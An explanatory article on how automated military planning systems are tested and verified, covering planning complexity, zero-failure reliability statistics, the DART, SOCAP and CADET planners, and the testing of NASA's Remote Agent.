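# Complexity and Verification in Military AI Planning Systems

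## Automated planners and why large ones are hard to check

An automated planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and produces a sequence or schedule of actions meant to reach the goal. Armed forces use such programs to propose which aircraft should strike which target, how a force should move, or what to do after losing a base. Military staffs call each proposal a course of action (COA) and present several to a commander. Space agencies use the same kind of software to schedule the work of spacecraft.

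A planner's plans need to be checked before anyone relies on them. A tester can try every situation with a very small planner, but larger planners soon have too many situations to try. In war, an opponent has good reason to look for the untested ones. Much of the fullest published evidence on how to check such software comes from work outside the armed forces on a NASA spacecraft, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and programs that play Go. The methods and arithmetic also apply to military planners, but the setting is less comparable because nobody was trying to make the spacecraft fail.

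### How a planner works

For example, an air staff might have two aircraft, A and B, and face an enemy radar and a bridge. Four facts, each true or false, describe any situation: A is armed, B is armed, the radar works, and the bridge stands. All four are true at the start, and the goal is to destroy the bridge. The planner also needs a domain model, which describes what actions exist, when each is possible, and what each changes.

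| Action | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft strikes the radar | The aircraft is armed; the radar works | The radar no longer works; the aircraft is unarmed |
| An aircraft strikes the bridge | The aircraft is armed; the radar does not work | The bridge no longer stands; the aircraft is unarmed |
| An aircraft rearms | The aircraft is unarmed | The aircraft is armed |

The planner searches forward from the start. Neither aircraft may attack the bridge while the radar works, and neither can rearm while it still carries weapons, so the only possible first actions are strikes on the radar. The planner tries a strike by A. B can then strike the bridge, which reaches the goal and completes a two-step plan. Without B, the same search returns a three-step plan in which A strikes the radar, rearms, and strikes the bridge.

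In larger problems, many lines of search fail, and the program has to go back to an earlier choice and try another. A rule of thumb, or heuristic, ranks the choices so that the program tries promising ones first. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes a planner that worked this way aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Its plans placed activities on parallel timelines for the camera, the spacecraft's attitude, its power and so on, rather than just listing steps. This is closer to what an air staff needs when take-off times and tanker slots have to fit together.

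Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain that a domain file holds the types of object and the actions, and a task file holds the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The search program is separate from both files, so it can be free of faults while the domain file is wrong.

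Some planning software does its searching in advance by computing or learning a policy, which is a rule, table or neural network that gives an action for every situation. For the two-aircraft problem, the policy could be a table of sixteen rows. A large problem has too many situations to store a row for each, so designers train a neural network to replace the table. The network gives its output immediately, but it contains no list of conditions and effects that an inspector could read.

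Language models write a plan as text, and until recently they did it badly. Corrêa and his co-authors gave several models 360 newly made planning tasks, some with hundreds of objects. GPT-3.5 solved none of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three classical planners, which search a domain model, solved 234. Classical planners return only plans that are valid in their model. A language model doesn't guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find a plan where one exists, so the researchers ran every plan through a plan validator, a program that checks a finished plan against the domain model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a mixed design, in which a system of language-model agents works through PDDL. It raised the average success of GPT-5-mini on a standard set of planning tasks from 76.6% to 91.6%.

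### Growth in numbers

The state space is the set of all possible situations. Four yes-or-no facts allow sixteen situations, and each further fact doubles the number, so fifty facts allow about 10^15 and a hundred allow about 10^30. The number of possible plans grows just as fast. If a staff has twenty aircraft and can send each one to any of 30 targets or hold it back, there are 31^20 possible assignments, or about 7 × 10^29. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need some 21 trillion years. If every aircraft that flies also takes one of twelve take-off slots, the count rises to 361^20, or about 1.4 × 10^51, and that still leaves out fuel, tankers and weather.

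Planners use heuristics to avoid working through such a list, and a good heuristic lets them skip nearly all of it. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, the classical planners typically solved a task within seconds on one processor core. But the best of them left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved, even with half an hour allowed for each.

There is a mathematical reason to expect such gaps. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied the standard formalism, in which facts describe the world and actions have conditions and effects, as in the table above. He proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast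 method for one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Nobody knows a planning method that is fast on every case, and most specialists assume that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

The memory stays modest because the program can repeatedly halve the problem. To decide whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one situation to another, it tries every possible situation as the midpoint and checks each half in the same way. It then has to hold only about log N situations at a time. The search can still take very long, because with a hundred facts the shortest plan may in principle have on the order of 2^100 steps, the number of different situations a plan could pass through before repeating one.

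Bylander showed that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two conditions and two effects, and the strikes in the table have two of each. It becomes easier if actions can make facts true but never false, because then no plan needs more steps than there are facts. Air operations do not meet this condition, because a strike uses up the weapon and a flight uses up the fuel.

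The theorem concerns the hardest problems that can be written in the notation, and the problems of a particular air wing may all be easy. But on the usual assumptions, it rules out any guarantee that a general planner will always answer in time. Smith and colleagues accepted this from the outset. They wrote that a planner can fail by producing an incorrect plan or by producing none before the deadline. Since the number of options to search grows exponentially, any such planner will miss the deadline on some problems that do have a solution. They could only aim to show that the planner would finish on all of the most likely inputs and on a high proportion of the others.

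### Three sources of complexity

The most visible difficulty is the number of possible inputs. If each of the 20 aircraft may be serviceable or not, and each of the 30 targets defended or not, the planner can face 2^50 starting situations, about 10^15. A fault may also appear only under a combination of circumstances. A planner could cope with a late tanker or a closed runway alone, but fail when both happen on the same morning. Testers use coverage metrics to measure how much of the possible input or behaviour a set of tests exercises, but the Deep Space 1 team, which faced billions of possible inputs, knew of no such metric made for planning systems.

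The way a planner searches for a plan also makes it hard to test. A tester who sees a simple device give good results at two settings can reasonably expect a good result in between. The tester cannot assume this of a planner, because changing one number can alter the ranking of two choices early in the search and change everything that follows. The Deep Space 1 planner also took a random seed as an input, to settle choices that its rules left open.

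Language models have a related problem, in that their performance can depend on the names used in a task. Corrêa's team replaced every name in their tasks with a random string, which leaves the logic unchanged and makes no difference to a classical planner. GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 245 to 231. A staff that planned with a language model and renamed its bases and aircraft for secrecy might change the quality of its plans, and nothing in the domain model would show it.

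Links to other systems and to people also make a planner harder to check. During its search, the Deep Space 1 planner called the navigation software to break down certain goals and the attitude-control software to calculate how long each turn would take, so the same goals could lead to different plans if either program returned different results. A strike planner would similarly depend on target databases, weather reports and tanker schedules. If it received an outdated target coordinate, it would send aircraft to the wrong place even if its search worked correctly.

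People also change the plans that software produces. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes MrSPOCK, a planner built for the European Space Agency's Mars Express mission. MrSPOCK produces a skeleton plan, which a science team and an operations team then refine together. Checking the program's output would not cover the changes the two teams make.

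In *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a US Naval Postgraduate School paper, Johnson (2021) compares military tactical decisions with five civilian uses of AI, such as loan approval, shipping routes and self-driving cars. She rates the military case as extreme on every factor she considers, including uncertainty, time pressure, the variety of resources, human involvement and the presence of adversaries. The ratings are her own judgement, but they illustrate how the sources of complexity combine. For example, when a hurried operator with partial information gives the planner an unusual input, the search goes down an unusual path and the operator has little time to examine the result.

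### Checking a plan, a planner and a model

A program checks a finished plan against a domain model one step at a time. For each step, it checks whether the conditions hold and then applies the effects. After the last step, it checks whether the goal holds. The plan for A and B takes a handful of look-ups. Checking a thousand-step plan takes roughly a thousand times as much work as checking a single step, regardless of how many other plans were possible. Plan validators are therefore practical even where planning itself is very hard.

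Checking the planner is a much larger task, because it has to work on every input it may receive. A tester would have to show that each plan it returns is valid, that it returns one in time, and that no plan exists when it reports none. Proving that no plan exists is as hard as planning itself. Smith and his co-authors wanted to prove that the domain model could produce only plans that met the requirements. They thought this was possible for some requirements but almost certainly undecidable in general, meaning that no program could settle every case, so they used testing instead.

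Both kinds of check assume that the domain model is correct. In the example's model, a single strike always puts the radar out of action. If the enemy keeps a second radar on a truck, B will fly into a working air defence, but the two-step plan will still pass the validator because every condition in the model holds.

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, or "building the system right" in the old formula that Cesta and colleagues use. Validation, or "building the right system", is checking that the requirements and the domain model fit the real task and the real world. The domain model may not contain all the rules. In MrSPOCK, the requirement that two to five orbits separate consecutive maintenance windows was in a specialised solver outside the model, so an inspector who studied only the model would have missed it.

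Validating an automated military planner requires evidence about the world, which is scarce. Johnson notes that the data may be classified or may never have been stored, and that some of it must come from exercises and war games, which are costly to run. War games also depend on someone's model of the enemy.

### What a clean test record can prove

Where proof is out of reach, testers run the planner on many inputs and count the failures. Suppose that every test fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that all n tests pass. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

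(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and credited it to the statistician Hanley. It is accurate enough even for small numbers. At n = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%. A planner that has passed 300 tests may still fail on one plan in a hundred. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the number to roughly 474,000, and if programmers repair the fault, they have a new program to which the old results may not apply.

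The human work of testing a large planner is a bigger obstacle than machine time. At ten minutes a run, a hundred computers could run 300,000 tests in three weeks. But each output also needs a test oracle, a person or program that decides whether it is correct. The Deep Space 1 team spent six work-weeks running and analysing 289 cases, even though it had automated much of this work. At that pace, 300,000 cases would take about 6,200 work-weeks, or close to 120 years for one person.

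In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied the same reasoning to life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used the usual requirement for such systems, a failure probability of 10^-7 to 10^-9 for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10^-9 for ten hours, the average time to a failure is about 10^10 hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a failure, and even with 10,000 copies running at once they would expect to wait 114 years.

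They also examined two ways around this. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experiment, removing a handful of bugs cut a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. The fitted trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. The other way is to have separate teams write versions of the program and have the versions vote on the output. If the versions fail independently, a joint failure is very unlikely. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A staff that compares the output of two planners and trusts the plan when they agree is also assuming that the planners fail independently.

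Their argument has an exception for systems that rarely receive an input, which matters for planners. The test time depends on how often the system receives an input in service, and a flight computer receives ten or more every second. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, could meet the 10^-9 standard in 1.32 years of testing. They doubted that such cases were common, because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to run and someone has to judge every answer. If each test took ten minutes, which is still quick for a large plan, the testing would take about 7,900 years. A planner whose proposals are reviewed by staff may need a much less strict standard than 10^-9. A standard of 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 tests without a failure, which is laborious but possible.

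*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that the dependability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to show extreme reliability this way. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the British defence ministry's laboratory, takes a milder view. It argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they never try. This view seems more convincing for planners used at a slow pace and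 with modest requirements.

These figures all assume that the tests resemble real use. The simple model in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) gives every run the same probability of failure, which holds only if testers draw their cases at random from the situations the system will meet. Suppose a planner fails on 0.1% of fair-weather cases and 2% of bad-weather ones. If nine in ten tests have fair weather, the measured failure rate is 0.29%, but the true rate in a war fought half in bad weather is 1.05%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling how often each class of situation will occur and re-weighting the test results to match. The accuracy of the corrected rate then depends on how well the operating conditions were forecast.

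Testers also tend to check results as they go and stop when they like what they see. A team that restarts its count after every failure will eventually get a clean run, whatever the true failure rate. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* with an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not seen before. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, and it is useful to developers who have already dealt with the kinds of failure they know. The method still requires test cases drawn from real use, or a correction for how the test cases differ from real use.

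Nobody has such cases for a war that has not happened. The enemy will also choose some of the cases, and an opponent who searches for failures, as researchers did against the best Go programs, can make a rare failure frequent. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) makes some allowance for this. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, lists adversarial testing alongside statistical techniques.

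## DART and CADET, two early US military planners

In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States began moving troops to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield. That month, engineers installed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) at US Transportation Command, the headquarters that arranges ships and aircraft for American forces. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for it as a demonstration. Over the following years, developers of military planning software checked its plans mainly by having a second program test whether they were feasible or by asking experienced officers to grade them.

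### DART in the Gulf crisis

*The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a history by the contractor BBN, dates DART's first installation to 13–17 August 1990. The team then reworked the program for Desert Shield, and Transportation Command and European Command used the new version that winter. Popular accounts, such as Wikipedia's *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, date DART's introduction to 1991. Hedberg's *DART* (2002) reports that the team compressed an 18-month development into ten weeks of building and testing.

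This left little time to write requirements. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) lists the project's papers from that autumn. The concept of operations is dated 30 October and the functional specification 10 November. The test plan, the first test report and the user's manual are all dated 16 November, six days after the specification.

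An American deployment plan is a large database called time-phased force deployment data. Each record lists a unit or a cargo, its route and its dates. A medium-sized plan has about 7,000 records and a large one 40,000. With the older systems, a planner often waited days between running a transport simulation and changing the plan in response. DART let the planner select every record of a certain kind and change them all at once, search for common inconsistencies, and view the movements on a map. It then simulated the ships and aircraft to show what would arrive late.

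Staff officers still chose the forces and the objectives. They also entered into DART the number of ships and aircraft available, the capacity of the ports, and whether the Suez and Panama canals would be open, then judged the results and revised the plan. As late as December 1992, Berliner and his co-authors described building a whole plan from a list of major forces as an intended function. DART was therefore mostly an editor and a simulator, and it did little of the search that an automated planner does.

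DART's performance targets were about speed. Staff had to be able to refine a medium-sized plan within six hours and analyse three courses of action within two. Under "accuracy and validity", the functional description requires only that the database keep accurate information and let users undo changes. It sets no limit on how far simulated arrival dates could differ from real ones. BBN credited DART with cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning* reports a larger gain, from four days to a few hours, but for creating deployment plans within a theatre, which may be a different task.

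### The claim that DART repaid AI research

Writers on AI often repeat the claim that DART repaid decades of research funding, but there are at least two versions of it. According to Hedberg, Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said that DART had repaid all of DARPA's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) cites an August 1994 US Department of Commerce report for the broader claim that DART had repaid everything the US government had invested in AI and knowledge-based systems over 30 years. The second sum is larger because, as the National Academies note, other agencies also funded AI research.

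Neither version has strong support. Reis led the agency that had paid for DART, and said in an interview for DARPA (2007) that he left the directorship at Thanksgiving 1991. Tate was introducing the proceedings of the research programme that produced DART, and he gives no figure for the savings. The Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* drew on a questionnaire and expert advice, which are reasonable for surveying an industry but weak for auditing wartime transport costs. An audit would have to estimate what the same deployment would have cost without DART, given that the older systems would still have moved most of the same troops. The claim is best read as an official's estimate. Even if it is right, it covers only money, and a planner that saves a great deal of money can still make an occasional serious error.

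### SOCAP proposes and DART checks

In early 1992 the same research programme connected DART to SOCAP, the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning, which, unlike DART, generated plans. Bienkowski (1996) describes SOCAP in *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development*. Her team at the research institute SRI International built it on a general planner called SIPE-2 and demonstrated the connected systems at US Central Command in Tampa and at the Pentagon.

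SOCAP planned from the general to the specific. A user first chose a type of mission, such as a show of force. SOCAP then turned each known enemy threat into a goal and proposed an operation and a force to meet it. In later steps it added the movements that would bring those forces to the theatre, with stopovers and travel times.

SOCAP's plan named only the major forces. A second program, FMERG, looked up each force in a library of about 35 standard force packages and listed its units. It also used rules to add supporting units and supplies, then wrote everything to a deployment database. DART then simulated the transport. If it found a shortfall, the SOCAP users changed the plan and tried again.

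Suppose that a SOCAP plan requires a tank brigade to be in place within ten days, and the available ships need eighteen. The plan may be consistent with SOCAP's domain model, but DART will show the tanks arriving eight days late. A plan validator that used SOCAP's model would miss the delay if the model contained the wrong sailing time. DART had its own model of ships and ports, so it could expose some errors in the planner's model as well as in the plan. This was useful because SIPE-2 at first could not reason about time.

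DART could not assess whether the forces suited the mission, and it was poor at detecting omissions. SOCAP created goals only for threats in its database, so if a threat was missing, the plan would include no force to meet it. If a brigade's force package in FMERG's library lacked its fuel company, the brigade would arrive without fuel. Either omission would leave less to transport, which would make the plan more likely to pass DART's check.

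The programs were not fully independent either. In a later version of the chain, they shared a server that held locations and force data, so one wrong entry could cause errors in both the planner and the checker. DART also offered two transport simulators, but BBN and Carnegie Mellon University had modelled the newer one on the older, and it gave very similar results. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that either was right. Berliner and his co-authors list projecting losses of ships and aircraft to the enemy on the way only among the functions that DART supported, or might support, in part.

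Bienkowski wrote that the demonstrations showed it was feasible to use SOCAP for large-scale military plans, but not that it was operationally effective. Some critics doubted that a program like SIPE-2 could represent military principles such as economy of force. She replied that they overlooked its most promising uses, which were preparing complex input for simulators, exploring "what if" questions and doing tedious detailed planning.

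### How CADET built a battle plan

Transport planning depends largely on capacity and dates, but planning a ground battle must also account for how the enemy responds. Kott, Budd and colleagues developed CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, under US Army contracts from the second half of the 1990s, and describe it in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016).

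An Army commander starts with a sketch on a map and a short statement of who attacks where. Three or four staff officers then typically spend two to eight hours turning each sketch into a detailed plan, which for a division may involve 12,000 soldiers. They record the plan in a synchronisation matrix, a chart with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and supply down the side. CADET received the sketch as 2 to 20 high-level tasks and expanded them into up to 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

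The parts of such a plan depend on one another. A longer route may avoid the enemy, but it uses more fuel and delays the attack, and a unit that arrives late may have to fight where it expected to dig in. CADET therefore switched between kinds of calculation as it built the plan in small steps. At each step, it expanded the most important and most constrained tasks into 10 to 20 smaller ones, about 5% of the finished plan, then scheduled them, found their routes, and estimated losses and supplies. Its developers found that much larger or smaller steps gave worse plans.

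CADET scheduled tasks by narrowing the time windows in which they could start. For example, one unit might have to start seizing a hill between 30 minutes and two hours before another starts securing it. If the first unit can start between 06:00 and 07:00, the second must start between 06:30 and 09:00. If the second unit is free only from 08:00 to 10:00, its window shrinks to 08:00–09:00. CADET found routes with a standard shortest-path algorithm on a network of passable terrain. It estimated losses with a published attrition formula that the developers had adjusted to match the estimates of military professionals, which may not match real battles.

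When two windows did not overlap, CADET rarely went back to try something else. Instead, it completed the plan and highlighted the conflict. The developers had found that officers could often resolve such conflicts using information the program lacked, or they chose to accept the risk. This was a sensible way to support a staff, but it meant CADET, unlike a classical planner, could return plans that broke its own rules.

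CADET's developers also left out an explicit model of states and actions because they thought it would be too large to build. They accepted that CADET would lack the provable properties of classical planners. Without that explicit model, a plan validator has nothing to check the plan against. Since users could edit CADET's rules in the field, the version in use might soon differ from the one tested.

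CADET accounted for enemy actions with a staff technique called action-reaction-counteraction. For example, when one friendly unit passes through the lines of another, both are exposed to shellfire, so a rule made CADET look for enemy artillery within range and add an enemy bombardment to the plan. Further rules then assigned one unit to locate the guns and another to fire back. The chain stopped there because the developers found that further steps added detail without making the plan more useful.

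CADET used rules to choose one enemy reaction to each action, rather than searching through what might follow from each possible reaction. If the enemy had ten possible reactions and the staff ten answers to each, a full search would examine 100 sequences for a single action, while CADET followed one. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent enemy might avoid the reaction CADET chose, which would make a large part of the plan wrong. They expected this to be rare, because experts had written the rules with likely counteractions in mind. But the plan would omit any enemy action that the rules did not cover.

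### Nine officers grade the plans

Some officers had told the developers that tactical planning was an art, or that a computer's plans would be simplistic and predictable. The developers responded with an experiment they compared to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. They took five brigade-sized offensive operations from recent Army exercises, with different terrain, forces and enemies, and obtained the plans that human staffs had written for each operation.

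The developers had no record of how long the staffs had worked, but people familiar with such exercises estimated about 16 person-hours per plan. CADET produced each plan in less than two minutes. A retired Army officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing each plan and changed or deleted at most 2–3% of the entries. The total was about 0.4 person-hours per plan, excluding the time to enter the sketch. This is a fortyfold reduction, somewhat less than the "almost two orders of magnitude" that Kott and colleagues claim.

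The team prepared each plan in two styles to hide whether it came from people or from CADET. They tidied a copy of each human plan so that it looked machine-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to a copy of each CADET plan. This gave 20 packages. The nine judges were majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels from the Army and Marines. Most were on active duty, and two had recently retired. Each was to grade four randomly assigned packages, no two from the same operation, without being told how the plans were produced.

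The judges marked each plan out of ten for correctness and feasibility, and again for completeness, and compared it with the plans they usually saw. A five meant typical current quality. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. Kott and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant but don't name the test. They also give averages for the undisguised plans, so readers can calculate the averages for the disguised plans if each group received the same number of grades.

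| Author of the plan | Human-looking style | Machine-looking style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.9 | about 4.9 (calculated) | 4.4 |
| CADET and its editor | about 4.0 (calculated) | 4.4 | 4.2 |

On these figures, tidying a human plan without changing its content raised its grade by about a point, five times the gap between CADET and the staffs. With so few grades, this may be chance, but it suggests the judges were responding partly to presentation.

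The small sample also weakens the main result. Nine judges reviewed four packages each, which gives 36 reviews, or 18 for each side. If the reviews were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 × √(1/18 + 1/18), or about 0.67, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1.5 points in the staffs' favour to 1.1 in CADET's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, the team would have needed about 63 reviews on each side. The experiment found no clear difference, but it could easily have missed a considerable one.

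The CADET evaluation could not have detected rare failures. Suppose CADET matched the human average of 4.4 on 19 plans out of 20, but the twentieth was disastrous and scored 1. Its overall average would be 4.23, almost exactly what the judges gave it. Even if all five of the plans tested had been sound, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Any comparison of human and machine plans, including those the US Air Force made in 2025, needs a count of serious errors as well as an average grade.

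The grades also depended on the judges, who often disagreed about the same plan. Some disliked CADET's matrices because they thought a staff had wasted its time on so much detail. Nobody tested the plans in a simulation or an exercise to see whether those with higher grades did better. The developers could also have planted known errors in some packages and counted how many the judges found, which would have shown whether a good grade meant a sound plan. The judges did not grade predictability, although objections about it had helped prompt the experiment.

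In service, the main safeguard would have been the officer who reviewed CADET's output. Reviewing a plan of 500 actions in twenty minutes leaves 2.4 seconds for each action. Users had trouble understanding the large matrices, even though the format was familiar. They could watch CADET build a plan step by step, but most did so only a few times before they trusted it and asked for the whole plan at once. Kott and colleagues do not say whether the retired officer's changes in the experiment corrected errors or only improved the wording, so it is unclear how much CADET depended on him.

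An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth later tried CADET in a more realistic setting, as part of a set of planning aids. One team of eight officers planned by hand and another used the software. The team using the software was much faster and produced plans of similar quality, and observers saw no sign that the aids encouraged formulaic planning. With only one team on each side, though, the similar quality could be due to the officers' abilities as easily as to the software.

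## Testing NASA's Remote Agent before it controlled a spacecraft

Remote Agent, a program that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe during one week of May 1999, made plans and carried them out without human review, whereas CADET's plans went to an officer before anyone acted on them. Before the flight, Remote Agent's developers tested its planner on several hundred cases, and a separate group of NASA researchers used a model checker to search part of the program for errors. Both groups published their work, including their bug counts and an account of the failure that stopped the program in flight.

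Remote Agent, a civilian system, had two advantages that military planners lack. It faced no enemy, and its operators knew months ahead roughly what they would ask of it.

### The planner, the executive and the diagnosis program

Controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as spending an hour a day on navigation and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the three programs that carried out these goals.

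The planner turned the goals into a schedule. According to its domain model, running the engine took 2,416 watts, the engine had to be in standby immediately before and after, and the spacecraft had to point in one direction throughout. A plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on board. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) calls the planner the first automatic planner to operate in interplanetary space.

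The executive carried out the plan by breaking each activity into commands, sending them to the spacecraft's other software, and checking that the conditions each activity relied on still held. If an activity needed the camera on and the camera turned off, the executive tried to turn it back on.

The diagnosis program, Livingstone, used a model of the hardware to predict what the sensors should show after each command. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of failures that would explain them and suggested a repair. When no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and requested a new plan that accounted for the damage.

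The executive could therefore stop halfway through a correct plan, and the planner's tests would not reveal the problem.

### Choosing a few hundred tests from billions

Smith and colleagues described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, including the start time, the camera's state, the length of the spacecraft's turns and the random seed. Some parameters could take any whole number, so a test engineer chose a few values for each, largely by intuition. These values still allowed about 30 billion combinations, some of which the mission's rules excluded.

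The team reduced this number with all-pairs testing, which aims to include every combination of values for any two parameters in at least one test. Suppose a planner has three parameters, each either 0 or 1: whether the camera is on, whether the engine is running, and whether the previous plan failed. Testing every combination would take eight tests, but all-pairs testing needs only four: 000, 011, 101 and 110. In those four tests, the first two parameters take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11, and so do the other two pairs.

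If the planner fails whenever the camera is on and the engine is running, test 110 will reveal it. If it fails only when all three inputs are 1, all four tests will pass, because 111 is not among them.

The saving grows with the size of the problem because the number of tests rises only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A few hundred tests can cover all pairs among eighty parameters or more, and Remote Agent's planner needed 126.

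When an all-pairs test failed, it was often hard to tell why, because the test differed from the normal case in several ways at once. The team therefore added 119 "all-values" tests, each of which changed one parameter from a baseline known to work. If one of these failed, the changed parameter was responsible, and the engineers could look for the same cause in any failed all-pairs test that used the same value. Another 22 tests exercised the planner's connections to other software. This brings the total to 267 tests, though Smith et al. report 289 and Bernard et al. report about 269.

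The most realistic test equipment was scarce and ran no faster than real time. On one such testbed, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks. The planner took in a problem and returned a plan, and it hardly depended on the timing of other programs, so the team could test the planner on ordinary workstations and expect the same results in flight. The executive depended heavily on timing, so its ground test results were less certain to hold in flight.

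### A second set of rules for judging plans

Two programs served as test oracles. One simply checked whether the planner had returned a plan within the time limit. The other read the plan into a database and compared it with a list of requirements in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every X has a Y". A typical rule had this form:

For every activity A in the plan, there is an activity B such that A and B stand in the time relation R.

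For example, A could be a period of engine thrust and B a period of steady pointing, with R requiring B to start no later than A and end no earlier than A. For each period of thrust in the plan, the oracle then searches for a period of steady pointing that contains it.

The oracle also converted the domain model's own rules into logic and checked the plan against them, as a plan validator does. That check would have missed an error in the model. For example, if the developers had left out the pointing rule, only checking against the separate list could have caught a plan that turned the spacecraft during thrust. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in English and did not need to know how the planner worked.

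Smith and his colleagues acknowledged that this list could be incomplete and that the English might not match the logic, but the list was still much shorter and easier to review than the domain model. An air staff could similarly have its operators, working separately from the planner's developers, write down the airspace and weapons rules that every plan must obey.

Testing still required people, even with the oracles. A typical test cycle took 5.6 work-weeks, of which running the tests and the oracles took only 0.1. Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took the most time, three work-weeks, because the planner's inputs or interfaces changed with every release, sometimes without notice. The team received a new release every six to eight weeks, so testing one release could take nearly as long as the wait for the next.

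Reviewing the oracles' output took another week and a half. The oracles reported which requirement had failed but not why, and fifty failed cases might come from fifty bugs or from one. Missing plans took longer to diagnose than incorrect ones, because an incorrect plan contained the offending activity and the oracle identified it. When there was no plan, the analyst had to look for signs of excessive backtracking in the record of the search, or compare that record with one from a similar case that had worked.

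### What the parameter tests found and missed

Smith and his co-authors sorted the planner's bugs by type and by how the team found them. The "other means" category covers bugs found by the 22 interface tests and bugs that developers came across during their work.

| Type of bug | All-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Other means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
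| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface with other software | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| Search program | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

The two sets of parameter tests found 74 of the 84 bugs (88%) that led to missing or incorrect plans, but only 55 of the 109 interface and search-program bugs (about half). The parameters described the problems given to the planner, which probably explains why the tests were better at exposing errors in how it handled those problems than errors in the surrounding software.

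The all-pairs tests were most useful for missing plans, where they raised the number of bugs found from 20 to 32. For incorrect plans, they raised it only from 37 to 42. The researchers suggest that the planner often runs out of time because several rules interact, and that changing one parameter is less likely to trigger such an interaction. They expected most bugs to need only one or two particular values, in which case testing every combination of three would find few more, but they had no data to confirm this.

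The team knew of one bug that depended on a combination of three values: the time the engine took to start, the time left before the next period of navigation pictures, and the time the spacecraft took to turn from its thrusting direction to the first asteroid. Suppose, for illustration, that the start-up and the turn must both finish before the pictures begin. A 30-minute start-up and a 20-minute turn will fit if an hour is left, but not if only 45 minutes are left. Any two of the three values may be harmless without the third. All-pairs testing missed the bug, and the team found it by luck while connecting the planner to other software.

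Testing every combination of three values might also have missed the problem, because the tester still had to choose the right values. An equation relating the three times would show exactly where the problem begins, but the test generator had no access to the domain model that contained this information. The test engineer had also assumed that no turn lasted more than 20 minutes, although some could take over an hour.

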